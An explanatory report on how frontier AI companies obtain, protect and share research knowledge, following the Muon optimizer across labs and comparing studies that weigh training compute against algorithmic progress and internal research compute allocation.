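# How frontier AI developers obtain, guard and share research knowledge

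## What AI research knowledge is and how it moves

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Its research knowledge is everything it knows about building them: methods, settings, data choices, failed experiments, and the skill of its staff. The company produces some of this knowledge itself and gets the rest through papers, new employees, downloadable models and partners. Some knowledge also leaves by the same routes. Companies try to control this flow, and they succeed far more with some kinds of knowledge than with others because of how models are made.

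### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in grids (matrices). Given some text, the model calculates which piece of text, or token, probably comes next. Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages, and a developer can learn something different at each.

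Developers begin by gathering text, code and images as training data, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding how much of each source to use. Testing every mixture at full size would cost too much, so they train small models and extrapolate from the results. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of six fully open models, chose its mix by predicting the scores each candidate would reach on standard tests at production scale.

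Next comes pretraining, in which the model repeatedly guesses the next token in stretches of text. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm called an optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and uses a great deal of compute, meaning calculation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one such run by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, in passages of about 4,000 tokens at first and a million by the end.

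During the training run, the error rate kept jumping, and restoring an earlier copy of the model only postponed the next jump. DeepSeek's engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in one type of layer and found two remedies: capping certain values inside the network, and using a slightly older copy of the weights to select which part of the network handles each token. Both worked, though DeepSeek's researchers admit that they do not fully understand why. Developers gain this kind of knowledge only by training very large models and running into such problems.

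Pretraining produces a base model that contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. In the later stage, called post-training, developers first show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to success. The reward can come from people's stated preferences or from a program that checks a proof or a piece of code. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The research knowledge at this stage covers which tasks to set, how to score them and what order to do things in.

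Throughout this process, developers alternate between adjusting a model and testing it. Bengio and colleagues warn that test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. A company that has learned which scores to trust therefore has an advantage, even if all its tests are public. After testing, the company may publish the weights, sell access to the model while keeping the weights private, or use the model only internally.

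### Five kinds of knowledge

The easiest research knowledge to copy is an idea that fits in a paper. A competent engineer who has read a clear description of a new layer or training rule can often program it within days, and nobody can take the idea back once it is out. Finding out whether it works in one's own system is still expensive.

A training recipe is the full set of choices (architecture, data mix, settings, order of steps) that produces a particular model, and an outsider can copy it only as far as the developer has disclosed it. DeepSeek gives the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model's weights is. It also gives the total amount of data and some broad categories (mathematics, code, web pages, long documents). *K2-Horizon* is an example of fuller disclosure. Its developers released the training data, the code, the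 logs and copies of the weights from every stage. A reader who wanted to repeat the work would still need the compute, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

A model's trained weights are stored in a file that can be copied perfectly. Anyone who obtains the file has the finished capability without paying for the training, so companies that sell access guard it closely, while developers of open-weight models post it for anyone to download. The weights reveal the model's architecture but very little about the data or the attempts that came before. A rival without the file can still get part of the capability by distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's outputs.

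Records of failed experiments would be easy to copy, since "we tried this and it did not help" takes one line, but outsiders seldom see them. They are valuable because they save the next team from wasting compute. For example, researchers spent ten years publishing proposed replacements for the standard optimizer. Michael Crawshaw, a mathematician quoted in Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), calls the result a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". The papers are all public, but knowledge of which ones to skip is scarce.

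Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not fully written down, such as a sense of which fluctuations in a training curve matter, or which setting to suspect when a new method works worse than expected. People acquire it slowly by working alongside someone who has it, and companies can acquire it quickly by hiring that person. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026) reports a typical case, in which Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief, to join OpenAI. An employer can forbid departing staff to take documents, but it can do much less to stop them from using their experience elsewhere.

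### One technique on its travels

An optimizer called Muon has passed through most of the channels that connect AI companies, and much of its short history is public.

For about a decade the standard optimizer was Adam, with its variant AdamW. Muon updates each matrix of weights as a whole, rather than adjusting every entry separately as Adam does. It keeps a running total M of recent gradients, which measure how the error changes with each weight, and factors it as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of the directions in the proposed update. Muon discards Σ and applies UVᵀ, so that every direction counts equally. According to the PyTorch project, which maintains free software for training neural networks, a few strong directions usually drown out rare but important ones, and Muon corrects this imbalance.

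Keller Jordan and several others devised the Muon optimizer in 2024 for a contest in which enthusiasts competed to train nanoGPT as fast as possible. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had published nanoGPT as a compact training program. Jordan announced Muon on Twitter and wrote a blog post instead of a paper. In *Muon optimizer*, the public code page, he reported over 30% better use of training examples for under 3% more running time, and anyone could install the program with one command. The idea was therefore available to every company at the same time, for free. OpenAI later hired Jordan, which gave it more than the public release had.

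Whether Muon would work on a large model was another matter. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, tested it at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and found that its advantage faded as they trained larger models on more text. They identified two problems. Some weights kept growing, so they added weight decay, a standard device that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The size of the updates also depended on the shape of the matrix: for a matrix of A rows and B columns, the typical change to an entry is √(1/max(A,B)). Large matrices moved too little and small ones too much. The corrected rule is

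W ← W − η(0.2 · √max(A,B) · UVᵀ + λW)

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. The factor 0.2 brings the updates to about the size that AdamW produces, so a developer can switch over and keep its old settings. With these changes Liu and colleagues matched AdamW's results with about 52% of the training compute. They released their code and intermediate copies of a 16-billion-parameter model. They also recorded two things that had not helped: calculating UVᵀ more precisely, by running ten rounds of approximation instead of five, and tuning the momentum, the setting that governs how long old gradients linger.

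Other developers adopted the improved version and changed it again. Moonshot used Muon to train its trillion-parameter model K2, and added QK-Clip to stop values from growing out of control in the attention mechanism, the part of a model that determines which earlier words matter for the next one. *Motif 3* (2026) also uses QK-Clip. DeepSeek left it out because its architecture already limits those values. DeepSeek also runs ten rounds of approximation, which Liu and colleagues had found no better than five, but it changes the formula for the last two. A negative result may not hold under different conditions, so a rival may have reason to try again.

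Muon also spread through software suppliers. PyTorch now offers both Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's as options, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes support for Muon and for Moonshot's safeguard in software built for the largest training runs, so an engineer can use the technique without reading about it. Computing UVᵀ exactly is slow, so Muon's inventors had approximated it by repeatedly applying a polynomial with adequate coefficients. The academic mathematicians Robert Gower, David Persson and Noah Amsel then worked out the best possible coefficients for each round. According to the Simons Foundation article, Amsel says that Microsoft Research uses their method, as do some frontier-scale models.

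kexue.fm's *Muon Optimizer Guide*, by one of the people behind Moonshot's version of Muon, covers practical know-how that falls between papers and code. About a year after Muon's release, at least four versions were in circulation, differing only in a scaling factor. Three of them need a learning rate about ten times Adam's, and an engineer who keeps Adam's rate will wrongly conclude that Muon is far worse than Adam. The author suspects that this mistake explains some of Muon's bad reviews. The developers of the software library Keras also got the scaling factor wrong, because they copied it from PyTorch, which stores its matrices the opposite way round.

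Reports also differ on how much Muon gains. Moonshot's result amounts to a doubling of efficiency. PyTorch reports a smaller gain: a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached the level of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, about 25% faster with Muon than with AdamW. According to the kexue.fm guide, newcomers can expect slightly better results than with Adam. The first report concerns compute, the second speed and the third the quality of the result. A company deciding whether to switch therefore has to run its own tests, and the results become private knowledge.

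The large models that PyTorch lists as Muon users come from Moonshot, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, all Chinese companies that publish weights and technical reports. The list is better evidence of which companies publish than of which use Muon, because a company that keeps its methods secret could have adopted Muon in 2024, or found something better, and outsiders would have no direct way to tell.

Muon did not need every channel. The main ones, apart from theft and leaks, carry the following.

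| Channel | What can come into a company | What can go out |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, blogs, public code | Ideas and parts of recipes | The same, if the company publishes |
| People | Tacit knowledge, memory of failures | The same, when staff leave or talk |
| Models | Open weights to study and build on; outputs of rivals' products | Weights, if released; outputs of anything on sale |
| Suppliers and partners | Tested software, hardware advice, joint results | Whatever the work requires and the contract allows |
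| Evaluators and governments | Test results and warnings | Documents and access granted for oversight |

### From the Transformer to GPT-4

AI companies were once unusually open. In the 2010s American technology firms attracted many leading academics, partly by promising that they could keep publishing (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*). In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, the architecture that most leading models still use. The idea could be explained in a paper, so it spread easily. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and one of the eight researchers, Aidan Gomez, later co-founded a competitor, Cohere.

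ChatGPT, released in November 2022, showed how much money language models could earn. When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave test results at length but withheld the model's architecture and size, the hardware and compute, the training method and the make-up of the training data, citing competition and safety. By early 2024, Albergotti reported, Google was sharing little about how its Gemini models worked, and Anthropic was publishing its safety research but holding back findings about capabilities. Meta still published its research and released its models' weights.

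Companies have reasons both to publish research and to withhold it. Publication helps with hiring. Nicolas Chapados of the software firm ServiceNow told Hemmadi (2024), in *Publish or profit*, that a research group proves to potential recruits and customers that the firm is serious about AI. Publication also brings in work the company did not pay for. Cohere built a model covering 101 languages with thousands of outside researchers, and what it learned improved its commercial products. Publication also lets others examine the work. DeepSeek described its two stability remedies in the hope that others would work out why they succeed, and the mistake in Keras was found because the code was public.

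Secrecy protects a company's lead over its rivals. A method that halves the cost of training is worth most to a company while its rivals still pay the full cost, and each detail the company publishes helps them catch up sooner. According to Hemmadi, ServiceNow is less likely to publish on technology it is currently building into products, and when it does publish, it uses public data in place of its own. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, thought a start-up should publish research only once it is profitable.

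## How much progress rests on shared knowledge and how much on company secrets

Moonshot published its version of Muon, so every company that adopted it could benefit, whereas keeping it secret would have improved only Moonshot's own models. Researchers use this difference to estimate how much AI progress comes from shared knowledge, how much from company secrets, and how much from larger training runs. Their estimates vary widely, mainly because the companies with the strongest models seldom publish how much compute they use.

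### Tracing techniques to their first paper

The simplest approach is to list the techniques inside large models and look up who invented each one. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) did this for the ten language models trained with the most compute, among those their developers had publicly documented by June 2023. Starting from a survey of the field, they identified 26 techniques with at least one inventor at a company, including the Transformer and mixed-precision training, which speeds up training by doing much of the arithmetic with numbers stored in fewer bits. They then found the earliest paper on each technique and checked which of the ten models used it.

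Google, excluding its sister laboratory DeepMind, had originated 14 of the 26 techniques, OpenAI five and Meta three. Counting each technique once for every model that used it gives Google 55, OpenAI 19 and Meta 13. The ten models came from both American companies and Chinese ones such as Baidu and Huawei, so in 2023 competitors in both countries were building on much the same published techniques.

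Cottier and colleagues call their choice of techniques "somewhat arbitrary". They left out techniques that came only from universities, and they counted the Adam optimizer among these. They dropped weight decay because it originated in older statistics. They also dropped restarting a training run from an earlier copy of the model after the error rate jumps, because they suspected that many teams did this without reporting it. Removing a single entry, prompting a model with examples, would put Meta ahead of OpenAI.

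A more serious limit is that they had to exclude GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 because the developers had disclosed too little. They also could not trace methods that companies never published, since those have no first paper to find. The count can therefore show how widely companies used public knowledge, but not how much private knowledge they added.

### A regression on 809 models

Private knowledge should still leave a trace in the results, because a company with better methods gets higher scores from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for that trace at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They calculated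 training compute with a standard approximation: six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which range from minus to plus infinity and equal zero at a score of 50%. The training compute is c, and β is the gain from multiplying it by ten. The term δ depends only on which of three periods, each nine months to a year long, the model came out in. It captures improvement across the whole field at a given level of compute, which Mertens and colleagues call shared algorithmic progress. The term ν depends only on the company and measures how far its models outperform those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The term ε is the remainder for the individual model.

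The fitted value of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. With equal compute, models from the last period, which began in July 2024, scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first period. Dividing this gain from better methods by β converts it into an equivalent increase in compute, a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a late-2024 model. A method that doubles efficiency, as Muon did in Moonshot's tests, adds 0.24 to the log-odds.

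To compare the importance of the factors, Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. The factors overlap because later models tend to be larger and some companies train larger models than others. An analyst who adds compute to the equation first credits it with everything it shares with date and company, while one who adds it last credits it only with what the other two could not explain. The Shapley method averages how much each factor improves the fit when it is added, across every possible order.

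Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remained in the residual, ε. Company effects explained 14% to 34% and shared progress 3% to 10%, depending on which group of models the researchers examined.

A separate calculation gives a very different result for the frontier. The highest-scoring model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 30.2%, and the highest-scoring model of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues added up the terms of the equation for each model and worked out compute's share of the total. Compute accounted for 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5, which they summarise as 80–90%. They conclude that scale drives advances at the frontier and that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute.

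The change from one model to the other is easier to interpret than the shares. Estimated training compute rose by a factor of about 5,000, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 operations.

| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute (3.7 × 0.789) | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

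Compute accounts for more than the entire improvement, and a large negative entry for the individual model cancels the excess. Taken literally, that entry means that GPT-4.5 used compute much less efficiently, relative to OpenAI's standards, than Llama 2 did relative to Meta's. The shortfall is equivalent to wasting about 98% of the compute. GPT-4.5 may instead have used far less compute than the study assumes.

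### Company effects and the 41-fold spread

The company effects are the study's evidence for a "secret sauce". The table below gives them for the ten main developers, with the uncertainty of each estimate and its equivalent in compute. A factor of 10 means the company needs a tenth of the compute a small developer would need for the same score.

| Developer | Company effect (standard error) | Equivalent compute factor |
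|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60.5 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 |

The estimates are least precise for the most secretive companies. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard error is nearly as large as the estimated effect, so the data are consistent with either no advantage over small developers or a very large one.

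A company effect can also arise without secrets. Mertens and colleagues list good datasets, skilled engineering and "teacher models" among the possible causes. Nvidia, for example, made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original, which acted as the teacher. The compute formula covers only the small model's own training, so Minitron looks extraordinarily efficient. Its high place in the table may therefore owe a good deal to uncounted compute and to a method that Nvidia has published.

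Secrets can also affect the other terms. If several companies privately make the same discovery in the same year, their models improve together and the gain appears in the equation as shared progress. If one company makes a breakthrough halfway through the period, its constant company effect captures only part of the gain and the rest goes into ε.

The ε term covers the differences between models that remain after removing the effects of compute, date and company. The researchers ranked these differences among the models of the ten main developers. A model at the 90th percentile converted compute into test performance 41 times as efficiently as a model at the 10th percentile. This figure compares individual models, each judged against what is normal for its own company and period. The largest gap between companies is about 26-fold, between Nvidia and DeepSeek. Because the ranking pools all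 ten companies, the 41-fold figure also does not measure the spread within any one of them.

Some of the 41-fold spread probably reflects real differences between recipes. Some comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for one subject may do badly on a general test. The spread grows to 186-fold on MATH Level 5, a mathematics test. ε also includes errors in the compute figures. If even a modest part of the spread is real, a rival would learn much more from a company's best recipe than from its typical one.

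Methods matter most for models behind the frontier. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% using 10^23.1 operations, and Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% using 10^21.4, about a fiftieth as many. Mertens and colleagues attribute this reduction in nearly equal parts to shared progress (0.7 orders of magnitude) and company effects (0.8). When they include small developers, the reduction is nearly 8,000-fold.

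### Anthropic's account of its own progress

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a very different explanation of recent progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In the article he released the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been so rapid in the past few years that it was the main source of growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any training run above that level.

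Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure on social media. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. One was Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training runs and commented on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user's post on the forum LessWrong. He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models began with a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. After the disclosure he halved the number of chips. He also noted that the disclosure covered only "most" models, and he suspects that Anthropic's largest models did exceed 10^26.

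Kaplan and the MIT researchers are partly talking about different things. Kaplan's algorithmic progress includes every improvement in method that Anthropic uses, whether its own staff invented it, a new employee brought it or a Chinese competitor published it. He could be right about its importance even if most of it were public. The MIT researchers' company effects cover only the lasting advantage one company has over the others.

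Mertens and colleagues also count compute differently from Kaplan, including only the training of the finished model. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning. A company may run thousands of small experiments to find a method that reduces the compute its final run needs. An outside analyst who sees only the final run will attribute the saving to better methods, although finding them took a great deal of compute.

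The MIT data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. When Mertens and colleagues added back ten of these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. This is because reasoning models can outperform models with better pretraining loss. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, for example, scores 149 on an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests, while GPT-4.5 scores 137 despite its better pretraining loss.

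These differences only partly explain the disagreement. The MIT researchers expect developers without rapidly growing compute to fall behind at the frontier, whereas Kaplan describes frontier models that came from quite modest training runs. By the MIT estimate, GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 operations. Most Claude models of 2026 used less than a fortieth of that, and the best of those are much more capable. Either methods became at least forty times as efficient in less than two years, or the estimate for GPT-4.5 is too high. If methods improved that much, they would have become more important than scale after the MIT data end. If the estimate is too high, methods would already have mattered more during the study period than the results suggest.

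### What happens when the compute figures are wrong

OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters GPT-4.5 has or how much text it trained on. For 16 models in this position, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they warn are very uncertain. A simple calculation shows how much these estimates matter. The rise of 2.5 in log-odds from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 is based on test scores, so a different compute estimate would change only how much of the rise is credited to compute and how much to other factors. The calculation can keep β at 0.789 because one model among 809 has little influence on it.

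| Compute used by GPT-4.5 | Credit to scale | Left for methods and everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27.6 (the study's figure) | 3.7 × 0.789 = 2.9 | −0.4 |
| 10^26.6 (ten times lower) | 2.7 × 0.789 = 2.1 | +0.4 |
| 10^25.6 (a hundred times lower) | 1.7 × 0.789 = 1.3 | +1.2 |

If the estimates are ten times too high, scale still explains most of the improvement, but if they are a hundred times too high, it explains only about half. Outsiders overstate the role of scale when they consistently guess too high for the top closed models, which McCandlish says happened with Claude. Random errors, too high for some models and too low for others, would instead flatten the fitted line and understate the role of scale.

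Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 estimated models and found that scale was still the main source of frontier progress. The best model in the reduced set, DeepSeek V3, scored 73.2%, which is 1.8 higher in log-odds than Llama 2. The researchers attribute 1.5 of that increase to scale, based on training compute of 10^25.8 operations.

This figure also looks too high, even though DeepSeek published everything needed to calculate it. V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and six times the product of these numbers does give about 10^25.8. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of the network, about 37 billion parameters. Counting only those gives about 10^24.5, roughly eighteen times less. Scale would then account for 0.6 × 0.789, or about 0.5, of the 1.8. This is only a rough estimate, because a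 proper correction would require recalculating the figure for every mixture-of-experts model and refitting the equation, which would also change β. The same overcount may explain why DeepSeek, known for low-cost training, comes last in the table of company effects.

The result also depends on which models the researchers use to measure the benefit of compute. When Mertens and colleagues fit the equation to only the 61 larger models from major developers, β falls to 0.467 and the shared progress of the last period rises to 0.799. With these values, the growth in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 is worth 1.7, about two thirds of the improvement, and shared progress multiplies effective compute by about 50 instead of 7.5. Sixty-one models are too few for a precise answer, but they are the models most like those at the frontier, so the 80–90% figure looks like the upper part of a wide range.

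### How fast methods improve each year

Other researchers have estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that matching the image-recognition system AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, when AlexNet was introduced. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

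The problem with language models is that tests wear out. Within a year or two the best models answer nearly everything correctly, and the test can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining many tests into one scale. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, then gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D so that

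score ≈ σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and α sets how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should get half of it right. On this scale the original GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute F:

C = k · ln(F) + b

In this equation, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Frontier developers usually improve their methods and enlarge their training runs at the same time, which makes k and b hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe but differ in training compute, so any difference in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Using this value, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among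 frontier models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

Estimates of annual progress are very uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone implies a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Other ways of analysing the data gave central estimates from 2.7 to 20. The MIT figure of 7.5 for shared progress over roughly a year and a half comes to about 3.5 a year, near the bottom of this range. Direct comparisons of models are even less reliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a month of progress would give an annual factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

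Ho and colleagues' estimates also allow a direct comparison of methods with scale. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and they estimate that better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year even with no increase in compute, or a little over half of the progress. Their range for the contribution of methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths. The central estimate attributes much more of the progress to methods than the MIT study does, and the upper end of the range fits Kaplan's description. These estimates do not separate public methods from private ones, because b rises in the same way whether a developer read about an improvement or invented it in secret.

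It may also be impossible to separate the contributions of methods and scale cleanly. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). He supposes that a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A company that adopts the design and enlarges its runs gains more than the combined benefits of taking each step alone, and how to divide the extra gain between methods and scale is a matter of convention. Mertens and colleagues tested whether compute became more valuable as methods improved. Their estimates suggested that it did but were too imprecise to settle the question.

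If many methods behave like Davidson's example, a university group that reads about one gets a small improvement, while a competitor with a huge cluster of chips gets a large one. Publishing a technique can then widen the gap between rich and poor developers. In a regression like the MIT one, this could show up as a company effect even though the company has no secret.

Davidson wants AI companies to publish their measurements of algorithmic progress. Each company can currently judge only its own progress. According to IT之家, McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their training data. He acknowledged that disclosing Anthropic's compute would hurt the company competitively, but decided the matter had become too important to keep secret.

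## How research knowledge is produced and restricted inside a company

Each frontier AI company learns mostly from experiments it runs in private, so Anthropic can measure its own efficiency but not its competitors'. A researcher proposes a change to how the company builds models, colleagues test it at increasing scale, and the changes that pass go into the next large model. Managers decide who gets compute and who may see the results.

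### From an idea to the next large run

A researcher with an idea, such as a new optimizer, usually starts by training two small models that differ only in that respect. If the changed model finishes with lower pretraining loss, the idea goes on to further testing. A test may take only hours, so one person can run many in a week. The software saves the code, the settings, the data and the loss at every step, and colleagues on the same team can normally look these up. It does not save why the researcher tried the idea or how they interpreted the result, unless someone writes a note.

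The team then repeats the comparison at several larger sizes. Gains often shrink with scale, as Moonshot found with Muon, and they can even reverse. An example with invented numbers shows how. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor. Suppose that the loss above this floor falls with training compute C as follows:

loss above the floor = a · (C / 10²⁰)^(−b)

For the standard method let a = 1.00 and b = 0.05, and for the new one a = 0.95 and b = 0.04.

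| Training compute (operations) | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 10^21 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 10^22 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 10^23 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 10^25 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

In the smallest test, the standard method would need almost three times as much compute to match the new one. In a run of 10^25 operations, the new method would need about five times as much compute as the standard one. A company that has paid for the mid-sized tests knows about this reversal, while a competitor that has seen only the smallest test does not. These larger tests are expensive, so few ideas get one, and the results matter to everyone planning the next model.

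Changes that pass also have to work together, since two improvements may solve the same problem and add little when combined. Those that do go into the shared codebase, where other researchers use them by default, often without knowing who found them or how. The code shows what the company adopted but little of what it rejected, so a new employee who wants to know why the team dropped an idea has to find an old document or discussion. At OpenAI and Anthropic, that often means searching Slack, the workplace chat service both companies mainly run on, according to *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

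The developer uses smaller training runs to predict how the next large one will turn out, and Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent tool for this. During the large run, engineers watch the loss and record each failure and repair, as DeepSeek's engineers did when their loss kept jumping. The finished model goes to the post-training teams, and its weaknesses give researchers ideas about what to try next.

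AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, now do much of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, by mid-August 2026 agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Each active experimenter was also running more experiments than at any time since counting began in January 2025. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

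The change also affects how know-how spreads among colleagues. OpenAI's internal help channels have gone quiet, and fewer researchers attend the office hours where specialists used to solve their problems. An agent leaves a written transcript of its work, unlike an office conversation, so more of the detail is on record. But specialists no longer hear when several people have the same problem, and researchers no longer learn how the specialists think.

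### How managers allocate compute

Researchers usually have more ideas than the company has chips to test them on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to show how the two inputs combine:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, doubling compute alone speeds it up by 37%, and doubling both doubles the rate of progress. If the formula also held for a single team, a manager who halved the team's compute would slow its progress by about 27% without dismissing anyone or forbidding any line of research. The exponents are rough estimates, and a team that studies very large models would probably slow down more.

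OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case. The company set it up in 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by then. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. Unnamed sources told the magazine that managers routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives took part in the decisions. The team still published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Nobody, including OpenAI, knows what the team would have learned from the experiments it could not run.

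Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* disclosed a little about how the company divides its research compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety research, and that the share was 12% within the portion used by AI-led work.

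Anthropic considers 6% a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs the company's safety filters. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute understates the share of effort. Another problem is that the estimate covers only one week. If one large training run was using half of the research compute that week, the safety share would have doubled when the run ended, with no change in the safety work.

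The other 94% covers most of the choices between research directions, and Anthropic did not break it down. A breakdown would show competitors which directions it is prioritizing. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that details of compute allocation could reveal a company's research strategy, or reveal a new pretraining run long before the model's release. Companies could keep detailed records of compute use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a log that lists every job's user, type of work, chips, hours, model and data. Anyone who could read the whole log would learn most of a company's research plan.

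### How much of the research AI does

In its September disclosure, Anthropic also estimated how much of its research and development Claude carries out. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded the result on a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous).

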